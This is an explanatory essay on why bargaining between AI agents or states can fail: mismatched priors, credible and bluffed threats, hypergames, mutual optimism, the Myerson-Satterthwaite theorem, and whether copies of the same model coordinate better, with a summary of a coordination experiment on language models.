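In the third case the company loses $10 million and the attacker loses $3 million. Neither made a logical error, and 0.3 and 0.6 could both be sensible estimates for an attacker that nobody has dealt with before. Clifton compares this to misperception between states, and suggests that many historical cases could be modelled as mistaken beliefs about someone else's prior.

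### Which mistakes cause the damage

Clifton concludes that if the two sides share a common prior, the attacker never has to carry out its threat. But in his model, this result requires only that the attacker be right about the Target's estimate, so the two can openly disagree about the facts. Suppose the attacker knows that 90% of agents like itself can make real commitments, while the Target puts the figure at 30%. If the attacker also knows the Target's estimate, it expects a refusal and makes no threat.

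The Target could try to prevent the disaster by announcing its estimate of 0.3. But a Target that privately believed 0.6 would also have a reason to announce 0.3, since that might save it $4 million. This incentive to understate, which Clifton notes, gives the attacker a reason not to believe the announcement.

A small error by the attacker can lead to an executed threat when a much larger one would not. Suppose the Target pays only if the true figure is above 0.4, a threshold that depends on what the attacker demands and what it threatens. If the attacker guesses 0.9 and the true figure is 0.5, the Target still pays, but if the attacker guesses 0.41 and the true figure is 0.39, the Target refuses. Narrowing the gap between the two figures would still make executed threats rarer if the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A guess of 0.6 and a true figure of 0.3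 would then lead to an executed threat in 30% of cases, compared with 2% for 0.41 and 0.39.

But an attacker that chooses its own demand can undo much of this benefit. A Target with an estimate of 0.3 will pay up to $3 million to save records worth $10 million. An attacker that guesses 0.32 and demands the most it thinks it can get will ask for almost $3.2 million, and the Target will refuse. To be safe, the attacker has to ask for less than its guess would allow. If it asks for 20% less, it can overestimate the Target's estimate by up to a quarter and still be paid.

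The model also requires that the threat itself tells the Target nothing. This holds if bluffing is free and bluffers make the threat as often as committed attackers do. If the Target instead expects only half of the bluffers to try it, then a threat raises its estimate from 0.3 to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46,$$

and it pays. As Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, explains, costly threats are often more credible because a state that lacks resolve might not be willing to bear the cost. Threats that cost nothing sometimes can't change the other side's beliefs at all.

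When bluffing has a moderate cost, the attacker may have to carry out its threat even under a common prior. Suppose both sides start with a prior of 0.3 that the attacker is committed, and a bluffer must spend $2 million to fake evidence of a commitment. In one equilibrium, every committed attacker makes the threat and about 64% of the others bluff, so 40% of threats are real and the Target is indifferent between paying and refusing. The Target pays half the time, so bluffers break even. In 15% of encounters, the Target refuses a committed attacker and the company loses its records. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* proves more generally that, under some weak conditions, no crisis bargaining game with voluntary agreements has an equilibrium in which the risk of war is zero.

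A common prior may also be bad for the Target. If both sides start from 0.6, nobody deletes any records because the Target always pays, and it pays bluffers as well as committed attackers. This is successful extortion rather than a bargaining failure, since the attacker gains. The company would rather have an agent that attackers know to be sceptical. The agent's developer might therefore train it to put a low probability on a commitment being real, much as a developer in the previous section might deploy an agent with a rigid idea of fairness. If attackers don't find out that the agent is sceptical, the company ends up in the third row of the table.

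### Whether a capable attacker would make this mistake

An attacker could consider a range of values for the Target's estimate, instead of a single guess, and work out how likely the Target is to pay. With a gain of $4 million from success and a loss of $3 million from a refusal, making the threat is worthwhile if the Target is more than about 43% likely to pay. An attacker that correctly puts this chance at 60% will go ahead, and in the 40% of cases where the Target refuses, it will have to delete the records. This happens even though the attacker is not mistaken about anything, because the Target's estimate is one more piece of private information.

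In an exchange in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman accepts that a bargaining problem could end in mutual destruction. But he argues that this should not usually come as a surprise, because capable AI systems would warn their principals with well-calibrated forecasts. Such forecasts would help most when the stakes are highest. If carrying out the threat cost the attacker $100 million instead of $3 million, the attacker would have to be more than 96% sure of success. Clifton replies that leaders might delegate to systems that can't forecast such a catastrophe, because they wrongly infer this ability from the systems' success in many other areas.

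### Why more data may not help

A system might also be good at most forecasts but bad at this one because, as Clifton explains in his post on weak identifiability, some models of another agent are *unidentifiable*, meaning that no amount of data from a given setting can distinguish them.

He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, the take-it-or-leave-it split from the previous section. Let the sum be 100, and suppose the Responder considers any offer from the Proposer below 40 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer costs it $F$ because it resents the treatment, and refusing one brings it $I$ because it expects better offers later. It therefore refuses unfair offers below $F + I$. Clifton considers two models of the Responder:

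| | Resentment, $F$ | Value of reputation, $I$ | Refuses offers below | Refuses offers below, if this is the last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly resentful | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Mostly building a reputation | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 |

A Proposer that watches the Responder play a thousand games against other people will see it refuse offers below 20. Both models predict this, so the games won't change the Proposer's beliefs about the two models.

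Now the Proposer has to make an offer in a game that both players know is the last. If it considers the models equally likely, it offers just over 15, which either kind of Responder will accept. If it starts out 90% sure that the Responder is building a reputation, it does slightly better on average by offering just over 5, which gives it an expected payoff of about 85.5 (90% of 95), compared with about 85 from the safe offer. In Clifton's example, the Responder is the resentful kind, so it refuses and both players get nothing.

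The example's numbers only just produce this result, which requires the Proposer to start out more than about 89% sure of the wrong model. Still, the example shows that a perfect Bayesian can make the mistake and that more data of the same kind will never correct it. Watching the Responder in a few one-off games would reveal which model is right, but that is much harder to arrange when the one-off event is a devastating threat.

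Clifton gives two reasons why the problem is worse when predicting another agent. There are more candidate models, because each agent may be modelling the others, including their models of it. Agents also have reasons to hide what they are. A company that refuses small ransom demands may have a firm policy of never paying, or it may just want to discourage further demands, in which case it will try to look as if it has such a policy. An attacker that thinks the second explanation more likely will expect the company to pay if the threat is large enough and clearly the last.

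Two agents may draw different conclusions from the same data, even when data could eventually settle the question. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2019) models players who see the same public data and interpret them by different reasonable methods. A common prior is the special case in which there is only one such method. In one example, two governors choose between a strong and a weak lockdown during an epidemic. A strong lockdown lowers a state's payoff by 1, and the disease lowers each state's payoff by $\beta$, the disease's growth rate, unless both states choose a strong lockdown.

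Suppose the true value of $\beta$ is 1.5 and both governors estimate it correctly from the published case numbers. Both would do best with strong lockdowns. But if one governor thinks the other probably inferred a $\beta$ below 1 from the same numbers, she expects a weak lockdown next door, which would make her own strong one useless. She chooses the strong lockdown only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other governor will too. As in the threat model, she can be right about the world and still cause a failure by misjudging someone else's estimate.

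In Liang's model, this becomes less likely as the governors see more data and more likely as the case numbers get noisier. Disagreement is also more likely when each observation has many features. In a second example, players value a good with ten attributes after seeing only 20 other goods, and the data almost always allow reasonable people to disagree enough to trade. AI agents that have met few counterparts, each with many relevant features, would be in a similar position. Even in the long run, more data might not resolve the disagreement. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, who showed that an arbitrarily small doubt about how the evidence relates to the truth can permanently prevent two people's beliefs from converging.

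### Not knowing who your partner is

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was the commenter who regarded both selection problems as cases of not knowing your partner. He still called them hard problems when he summarised Clifton's post in the Alignment Newsletter.

Shah added in the comments that it should usually be enough for one of the two agents to know its partner, and that if everything is deterministic, nobody would then have to carry out a threat. This holds in Clifton's model, where a threat is carried out only if neither agent knows what the other will do. An attacker makes no threat if it knows the Target will refuse, and a Target pays if it knows the attacker is committed.

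Clifton replied that principals can coordinate in advance. Shah answered that principals who can coordinate so completely might as well deploy a single agent. Another commenter thought there could be a middle ground, because agents will meet in far more situations than their principals can agree on in advance. This seems more realistic. Two companies could agree on how their agents estimate the chance that a commitment is real and still compete in everything else.

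Shah had also argued, in a draft of his summary, that two agents can't both have complete Bayesian beliefs about each other. If A has beliefs about B, and B has beliefs about A, then A seems to need beliefs about itself. Michael Dennis pointed out the standard solution. All agents have beliefs about the same set of possible worlds, and each world includes the state of every agent's memory, so "what A believes that B believes about A" has a definite meaning. Shah removed the passage. Clifton agreed that standard game theory avoids this problem by specifying a common prior, but added that someone then has to select that prior.

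Dennis replied that the agents need only a common set of possibilities, not a common prior, for their nested beliefs to be well defined. A common prior makes most levels of these beliefs unnecessary, but without one, every level may matter.

In the ransom case, the Target thinks a commitment is 30% likely, but the attacker thinks the Target's estimate is 60%. Suppose the Target also wrongly believes the attacker knows its estimate is 30%. It then reasons that a committed attacker would have expected a refusal and stayed silent, so this attacker must be bluffing. The threat makes the Target even more confident in refusing, even though the attacker has already installed the software.

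### When agents see different games

Dennis's condition, a common set of possibilities, can fail as well. Clifton notes that agents may model their interaction as entirely different games, and treats different priors as a special case of this. Researchers call such a situation a *hypergame*. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define it as a set of players $N$ together with the game that each of them perceives:

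$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N}).$$

Each perceived game $G_i$ has its own list of players, available actions and preferences. In the survey's example, two agents play rock-paper-scissors, but one doesn't know that scissors exists. That agent should choose paper, which can't lose in the game it perceives, and an opponent that understands this will choose scissors. The survey compares this to an analysis of the fall of France in 1940, and uses the term *strategic surprise* for the unexpected outcomes that differences between perceived games can produce.

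A negotiation can fail in the same way without any deception. Suppose the battery seller's agent names $90 as a final offer, as is normal in the market where it trained. The carmaker's agent trained in a market where people haggle, so it takes $90 as an opening bid and answers with $70, although it would eventually pay $90. The seller's agent takes this as a refusal and leaves. Each agent assigned zero probability to the other playing a different game, and a Bayesian can't learn about a possibility it has ruled out completely. Adjusting the probability that either agent assigns to a bluff would not fix this.

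Trencsenyi and colleagues classify hypergames by how aware the players are that they may see the game differently. In a *first-level* hypergame, no player suspects that the others see it differently. In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one player does, and at the third level players also consider what others believe about someone else's view. The battery sale could still go through at the second level, because a seller's agent that suspects haggling can say that its price is final or wait for another bid.

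Agents won't necessarily reach that level by themselves. A *hypergame Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own version of the game, so each player may see the others act as it expected and have no reason to question its view. The survey covers 49 studies, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, and finds that practical applications often use simplified versions of the theory and that hypergames lack a formal language. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) introduces a logic-based language, along with criteria for which actions are reasonable given how each agent sees the game.

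## When a shared prior prevents conflict and when it does not

Mismatched priors can rule out a deal even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each therefore expects 70 − 15 = 55 from a war and won't accept less than that in a deal. Together they need 110, so no division of the territory satisfies both.

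Political scientists call this *mutual optimism*. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar trace the idea to the historian Geoffrey Blainey and call it one of the most widely accepted explanations of war.

If both states instead believe that A has a 60% chance of winning, A needs at least 60 − 15 = 45. B expects 40 − 15 = 25 from fighting, so it will concede up to 75. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than war.

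In general, let $V$ be the value of the prize and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of fighting. Let $p_A$ be the probability of an A victory according to A, and $p_B$ the probability of an A victory according to B. A needs at least $p_A V - c_A$, and B will concede at most $p_B V + c_B$. There is no deal that both prefer to fighting if

$$p_A - p_B > \frac{c_A + c_B}{V}.$$

In the example, the two estimates differ by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, more than the combined costs of 0.3. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) gives the same condition for a plaintiff and a defendant deciding whether to settle out of court.

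If the two sides have the same estimate, the left side is zero and a deal exists, as in Fearon's model. A deal also exists if their estimates differ by less than 30 percentage points. In the ransom case, by contrast, two estimates could be very close and still fall on opposite sides of the threshold for paying. Pessimism doesn't prevent a deal either. If each state gives itself only a 30% chance of winning, both will accept any split that gives A between 15 and 85.

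The shared estimate doesn't have to be accurate. If both states believe A has a 60% chance when the true figure is 30%, they can still agree, although A will get at least 45, the most a well-informed B would have conceded.

Whether two sides settle also depends on how an outsider would decide the dispute. Yildiz describes a result by Andreoni and Madoff that compares judges who award everything to one side with judges who divide the award. Suppose a plaintiff is sure that the judge will be 60% convinced by the case, and the defendant is sure that the judge will be 40% convinced. If the judge awards the full sum when more than 50% convinced and nothing when less, each side is certain of winning. If the judge instead awards a share of the sum equal to how convinced the judge is, the two sides' forecasts differ by only 20% of the sum. With combined legal costs of 30% of the sum, they would settle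 under the second rule but not the first.

To resolve mutual optimism, at least one side has to change its beliefs, or the two have to change what happens if they disagree. More skilled negotiators can't solve the problem by finding a better split, because neither side would accept it.

### How sides with the same prior can still fight

Now suppose both states know that A would win a war with probability 0.5 and that A's cost of fighting is 10. B's cost of fighting is either 5 or 30, with equal probability. Both know these odds, but only B knows its actual cost. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

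War is worth 40 to A. It is worth 45 to B if B's cost is low and 20 if it is high, so B will concede up to 55 or up to 80. A therefore has two sensible demands:

| A's demand | If B's cost is 5 | If B's cost is 30 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B accepts | B accepts | 55 |
| 80 | War | B accepts | 60 |

A demands 80, and war follows half the time. War leaves A with 40 and B with 45, although both would have preferred an even split. Neither side is wrong about the odds. Economists call A's choice a *risk-return trade-off*, because A accepts some risk of war in return for a larger share if B gives in.

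To generalise, let $q$ be the probability that B's cost is low. Let $\Delta$ be the extra amount that a high-cost B would concede, which is 25 here, and let $C$ be the combined cost of a war with a low-cost B, which is 15. A makes the risky demand if $(1-q)\Delta > qC$, or

$$q < \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + C} = \frac{25}{25 + 15} = 62.5\%.$$

If $C$ were 150 instead of 15, the threshold would fall to about 14%. Higher stakes make the gamble less attractive but do not rule it out, as in a commitment race.

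B's prior plays no part in this calculation, because B knows its own cost and only has to compare A's demand with the value of fighting. Giving A and B the same prior therefore does nothing by itself. Correcting an error in A's prior could even cause a war, since A would make the safe demand if it wrongly thought that B's cost was low with probability 70%.

Announcing a low cost would not help B, because a high-cost B would save 25 by making the same announcement if A believed it. This is Fearon's explanation, and his model also has uncertain costs, while Slantchev and Tarar use uncertain military strength.

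A mediator could prevent every war in this example by proposing an even split, which A and either kind of B would accept. The *Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983, concerns cases that no mediator can solve. A version of the battery sale shows why. Suppose the battery costs the seller either $60 or $95 and is worth either $65 or $100 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each company knows only its own figure. A sale is worthwhile unless the cost is $95 and the value is $65.

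Suppose some set of bargaining rules led to a sale in every worthwhile case. A low-cost seller could pretend that its cost was $95. It would then sell only to high-value buyers, which it meets half the time, but at an average price of at least $95, for an average profit of at least $35 per sale. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules have to give a low-cost seller at least $17.50 on average and, for the same reason, a high-value buyer at least $17.50.

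Half of all sellers have low costs and half of all buyers have high values, so the rules have to provide at least $8.75 + $8.75 = $17.50 per encounter. The worthwhile sales create gains of $5, $40 and $5, which average only $12.50 per encounter across the four combinations. Some worthwhile sales must therefore fail under any rules.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial sale if the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and can each fall anywhere in their own range, and the two ranges overlap. The proof assumes that nobody has to trade at a loss and that no outsider subsidises the sale. It also assumes a common prior, so mismatched beliefs don't cause the failure. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, mention a similar result for war, that if either country can attack alone, in some cases no bargaining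 procedure can guarantee peace.

These results apply when agents can state their private information but can't prove it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure devices avoid the problem because each agent can check what the other reveals.

### Whether rational agents must share a prior

Fearon shared Harsanyi's view that rational agents can disagree only if they have different information. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

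For example, suppose A and B both initially think A has a 50% chance of winning a war. A's spies find evidence that raises A's estimate to 70%, and B's spies find independent, equally strong evidence that lowers B's estimate to 30%. If the states honestly exchange these figures, each can infer how strong the other's evidence is, and both return to 50%. In the opening example, this would create a range of deals from 35 to 65. But if A had started at 70% and B at 30%, without any evidence, hearing the other's figure would give neither a reason to change its mind.

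A weaker form of the theorem covers priors that are close but not identical. The closer the priors, the smaller the disagreement, relative to the stakes, that can remain common knowledge. This fits the condition for mutual optimism, where small disagreements don't cause conflict if fighting is costly.

Critics of the common prior assumption don't dispute Aumann's proof. Stephen Morris argued in a 1995 review that the standard theory of rational choice requires only that each person's probabilities be consistent and respond properly to evidence, not that different people start with the same probabilities. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that people were never at a stage before they had any information, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to have shared a prior then. Aumann published a reply the same year.

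Economists more often defend the assumption on practical grounds. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) describe the usual argument that people with enough common experience will stop disagreeing. As the previous section explained, they show that people can keep disagreeing if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence. Stastny and colleagues compare choosing a prior to choosing a fairness rule, since both choices can have several reasonable answers.

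Fey and Ramsay add that it may be impossible to tell different priors from faulty reasoning. They prove that any finite game between rational players with different priors is strategically equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. The reverse also holds. They prefer to model imperfect processing because it explains the disagreement.

This debate matters less for AI agents than for economic theory, because two companies can deploy agents with different priors even if ideal reasoners would all share one.

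### The dispute over mutual optimism as a cause of war

In the opening example, the states were optimistic because they had different priors. Optimism can also come from private information, but Fey and Ramsay argue that rational states with a common prior would not go to war because of that kind of optimism.

They illustrate their argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher roll wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, because it beats three of the six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and play only if he has at least a 4, so Alice can't win with a 4 and should wait for a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only 6s, which would tie and cost both players the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

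Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for two countries with a common prior. In their model, war happens only if both countries stand firm, and it is common knowledge when it happens. Either country can choose a negotiated settlement instead, and its terms don't depend on which of them chose it. Let $W$ be the set of situations in which they fight. Let $p_i$ be country $i$'s chance of winning, $r_i$ its share in a settlement and $c_i$ its cost of war. If both countries were willing to fight, then on average over $W$,

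$$E[p_1 + p_2 \mid W] \;\ge\; E[r_1 + r_2 \mid W] + E[c_1 + c_2 \mid W].$$

Because the chances of winning and the shares each add up to 1, this would require 1 to be at least 1 plus the costs of war. Therefore $W$ must be empty. The result still holds under some kinds of flawed reasoning, such as ignoring bad news, but it can fail if the countries have different priors. In the dice game, for instance, Alice and Bob might both play if each believed their own die was loaded in their favour.

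Slantchev and Tarar reply that the theorem depends on letting one country impose peace on the other. Suppose war is worth 25 to each country, and the settlement would give 80 to one and 20 to the other. The second country prefers war, and a real country in that position could attack. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the first country will always choose the settlement. War is therefore impossible in the model even though neither country is uncertain about anything.

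They also argue that a threat of war is less informative than an agreement to bet. Alice would never agree to play with a bad roll, so Bob can infer from her agreement that her roll isn't bad. But a weak country might threaten war as readily as a strong one, because it hopes for a better deal and doesn't expect to fight.

In the model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one country makes a single offer to an opponent of unknown strength. They call the first country optimistic if it thinks the opponent is probably weak enough to justify a low offer, and the opponent optimistic if it is strong. In the version with only two types of opponent, weak and strong, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

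Fey and Ramsay had already objected that in this kind of model, the first country learns from a refusal that its opponent is strong, but can't then make the better offer it would like to make. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the objection holds only if there are just two possible strengths. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning could be 25%, 50% or 75%, the prize is worth 100, and war costs each side 10. If the first country thinks these chances are about 37%, 33% and 30% likely, respectively, it will offer 15, which only the weakest opponent would accept. After a refusal, it would still rather offer 40 and risk war than offer the 65 that would guarantee peace.

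They also show that if the first country could always block the war by reopening talks, it would never concede anything, because it could keep the existing division forever. The opponent has some bargaining power only because at some point it can start a war.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay consider models in which either side can choose to fight. They conclude that war can occur without mutual optimism, and that mutual optimism does not always lead to war. The earlier example in which A demands 80 supports the first conclusion, since both states agree that A's chance of winning is half.

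Much of this dispute is about what counts as mutual optimism, and the main results are compatible. When rational agents share a prior, private information can't lead them into a costly contest that both have to choose, as long as either can settle on fixed terms. One agent's private information can still lead it to start a conflict that doesn't require the other's agreement. Most of the failures that worry researchers are of this second kind, because an AI agent doesn't need its counterpart's consent to carry out a threat or walk away from a sale.

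### When different priors do no harm

Agents with different priors can sometimes agree immediately, even if both are extremely optimistic. Yildiz proved this in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) for a model in which two players divide a prize. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a split. If the other refuses, the prize shrinks and they try again. The proposer has an advantage because the other player would lose by waiting. The players are optimistic if their estimated chances of being chosen add up to more than 100%.

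Suppose the prize starts at $100 and shrinks by 30% after each refusal, and each player is certain of making every future proposal. If there are only two rounds, each expects to take the whole $70 in round 2. No split of $100 can give both of them $70 now, so they wait and lose $30, and both know from the start that this will happen.

With four rounds, the result is different. We can work backwards from the last one:

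| Round | Prize left | What each expects from waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $34.30 | $0 | The proposer takes everything |
| 3 | $49.00 | $34.30 | No deal |
| 2 | $70.00 | $34.30 | The proposer keeps $35.70 |
| 1 | $100.00 | $35.70 | The proposer keeps $64.30 |

In round 2, the other player's optimism means it will accept only a large share, which leaves little extra for the proposer. Proposing in round 2 is therefore not worth waiting for, and the players agree in round 1.

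More generally, let $\delta$ be the fraction of the prize that survives each round, and let $y_t$ be the amount by which the players' estimated chances of proposing in round $t$ exceed 1 in total. Let $S_t$ be the sum of the shares they expect at the start of that round, as a fraction of the prize then left. In any round where they would agree,

$$S_t = 1 + y_t\,(1 - \delta S_{t+1}).$$

The term in brackets is the proposer's advantage. If the players have high expectations for the next round, this advantage is small, and even a large disagreement about who will propose has little effect. They prefer to wait for round $t$ only if $\delta S_t$ is greater than 1.

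Yildiz's theorem guarantees immediate agreement if the optimism lasts long enough, but it needs several other assumptions:

- Each player knows the other's beliefs. Otherwise a player might hold out to build a reputation for optimism.
- The players don't revise their beliefs about later rounds as they talk. If they do, each may wait for events to prove it right and persuade the other. In Yildiz's later review, this kind of delay can waste about 17% of the prize.
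- There is no deadline soon. With a deadline, optimistic players may wait until the last moment and lose about half of the prize.
- The players are optimistic about their shares of a future agreement, rather than about something they can take without the other's consent.

The theorem also covers only two players. With three or more, according to the review, delays can occur even when optimism stays constant, although they become very short if the players can make offers quickly.

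The last assumption in the list excludes the war example. A state that expects 55 from fighting will still expect 55 however stubborn its opponent is, and Yildiz notes that players who are optimistic about such outside options may never agree. Li and Wong (2011), in *Optimism and Bargaining Inefficiency*, also studied optimism about the income a player would receive while talks continue. They found that if this optimism is strong but short-lived, the players wait until the uncertainty is over, and the loss remains substantial even if they are very patient.

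Yildiz's result is therefore more relevant to two companies' agents haggling over a price than to agents that can attack each other. Even in haggling, agents that learn during the talks may have a reason to delay.

### What a shared prior removes, reduces and leaves

If two sides have the same prior and the same information, Fearon's argument applies and there is a deal that both prefer to fighting. As Clifton points out, they can still fail to coordinate on a deal.

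| Cause of failure | Effect of a shared prior |
|---|---|
| Both sides have the same information but expect to win | Removes it |
| Both expect more bargaining power later because their priors differ | Removes it |
| An attacker misjudges how seriously the Target will take its threat | Removes it if bluffing is free, but not always if bluffing is costly |
| Each side has private evidence that it would win | Reduces it |
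| One side makes a risky demand because it doesn't know the other's costs | Leaves it |
| A side can't commit to keeping its promises | Leaves it |
| The sides make incompatible commitments or follow different fairness rules | Leaves it |

The reduction in the fourth row can be large. In the opening example, A's and B's estimates differed by 40 percentage points, and a deal was possible only if the gap was below 30. Suppose half of the gap came from different priors and half from private evidence. A shared prior would reduce it to 20 points, so a deal would exist even if neither side revealed its evidence. If they could also exchange that evidence honestly, the rest of the gap would disappear. If all 40 points came from private evidence, a shared prior would not narrow the gap unless the two sides could credibly reveal what they knew.

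## Does similarity between AI systems help them agree?

If two companies rent the same model, their agents can share a prior even if the companies never discuss priors. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced AI systems in use at any given time would closely resemble each other, and perhaps have mostly the same *weights*, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. He thought such systems could coordinate very easily, which would make bargaining failures between them relatively unlikely.

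### Why AI systems might be alike

Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer will deploy many copies of one model and adapt them to different jobs instead of training a new model for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to build a rival. Some will build one anyway, such as a state that doesn't want its security to depend on another state's AI. But a failed training run would be very expensive, so even these competitors will probably copy the method that has already worked. Developers will also use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which will make the later systems similar too. Smaller developers willing to try something different will eventually be able to afford it, but Hubinger expected the leaders to be far ahead by then.

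A commenter added that rival air forces fly broadly similar fighter planes, and that historically, very different military designs have mostly faced each other when distant societies first met.

Hubinger's prediction has partly come true. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that interacting agents often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones. It also cites studies that found models from different developers to be remarkably similar in their creative output, errors and strategic decisions. But several companies still train their own leading models, so two agents may run on the same model or on different models with similar training.

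It is more doubtful that similarity makes coordination easy. Another commenter objected that the same argument would apply to people, who are also very similar to each other and still fail to coordinate. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each is trying to gain something for itself. If one copy of a model sells a battery to another, a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, even though their weights are the same.

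Hubinger accepted that AIs would have conflicting preferences of this kind if their users did, but expected AIs to be much more alike than people are. He also thought most of the danger came from bargaining between AIs that serve people and AIs that pursue goals nobody intended. He argued that these two kinds of AI are unlikely to coexist if all systems are alike.

### How similarity could help or hurt

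Clifton replied that more similarity probably lowers the risk of bargaining failure, though he wasn't sure by how much. He suggested several ways this could happen, most of which had a drawback.

Agents with similar designs or weights will tend to have similar priors and model each other in similar ways. In the earlier ransom case, the company lost its records because the attacker expected the company's agent to think the threat was 60% likely to be real, but the agent put the likelihood at only 30%. If both sides had used the same model, the attacker's agent could have asked itself how likely it would think such a threat was to be real. Its answer would probably have been close to 30%, and it would have made no threat. However, similar agents can still have different information. The seller's agent in the battery case may be an exact copy of the buyer's, but only the seller's agent knows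 what the battery cost to make.

Similar agents will also tend to have similar ideas of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent went to different concerts and got nothing, whereas two copies of either agent would have met. This only works if the shared rule weighs both players' payoffs. Two agents that both follow the rule "get the most for my own side" would still go to different concerts.

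Agents with similar architectures may be able to verify things about each other more easily. This would reduce conflicts caused by private information and by promises that nobody can check. But greater credibility also encourages threats, as Clifton points out. If the company's agent could inspect the attacker's software and confirm that it will delete the records, the agent would pay, and other attackers would have more reason to try the same thing.

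Finally, some methods of reducing conflict work only if every bargainer uses them. Clifton's example is a *surrogate goal*, a fairly harmless extra goal that a developer gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something its principal values. Suppose each developer has a 60% chance of adopting such a method. If two companies use separately developed models, both agents have it 36% of the time, compared with 60% if the companies share a model. This advantage disappears if developers add the method only after their systems have diverged, because they then have to coordinate on adopting it.

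Similar agents also share their flaws. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it commit to high demands too early. If two agents use separately developed models, at least one has the flaw 19% of the time, and both have it 1% of the time. If they share a model, both figures are 10%. One flawed agent may do little harm if the other gives way, but two flawed agents can make incompatible commitments, and sharing a model makes that pairing ten times as likely.

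Clifton's example of a shared flaw is a design prone to producing AIs with unintended goals. If every developer uses it, each training run could produce a different goal, and many powerful systems would then have conflicting goals that nobody chose. Hubinger first took this to mean several goals inside a single system, which he considered unlikely. Another commenter explained that Clifton probably meant one goal per system, and Hubinger was not sure that this would happen either.

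All of these benefits require the agents to still be similar when they bargain, and Clifton warned that tuning them for different principals could make them less similar.

### Experiments with copies of the same model

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tests whether copies of a language model can coordinate in a single round without communicating. The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. They told each model that the other players were running the same model, showed it the payoffs and told it to maximise its own reward. They ran about 53,000 games and rotated the labels on the actions so that two copies couldn't seem to coordinate just by choosing whatever came first.

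The score depends on the players' total payoff $a$. Let $O$ be the best possible total, $W$ the worst, and $N$ the total in the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N. \end{cases}$$

In the battery game, the best total is 40 and the worst is 0. $N$ is 15, the average total in the equilibrium where each agent names its own favourite price three times out of four. Two agents that always agree on a price score 1. If each agent instead picks a price by tossing its own coin, they agree half the time and average a total of 20, which is a score of 0.2. A score slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

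The two larger models did well in the two-player games. Gemini reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, and a version of Bach or Stravinsky. A score of 0.5 in the battery game would correspond to a sale in about 69% of encounters.

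The open-weight models did best when both players had to choose the same action. In a stag hunt, where two hunters have to go after the stag together, the best models scored between 0.7 and 0.9. When the players had to choose different actions, several models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to reason their way to the same action, which helps only if the actions have to match.

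Some open-weight models also did very badly in Bach or Stravinsky, where the players do have to match. One of them, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88, which in the battery game would mean a sale in fewer than one encounter in 20. The two copies probably went to different concerts because each followed the rule "choose what I prefer". Of the seven games, this one is the closest to a bargaining problem, and two copies can do much worse in it than two agents that choose at random.

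The open-weight models had more trouble in larger groups. When two teams of two or three agents played games with three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below zero in nearly every type of game.

The study reports no games between different models, so it is unclear whether Gemini would coordinate as well with GPT-5.6 as it does with a copy of itself. It also reports no games in which the models weren't told their partner was a copy, so it is unclear whether they used that information. Two copies might match just because they react to the same payoffs in the same way.

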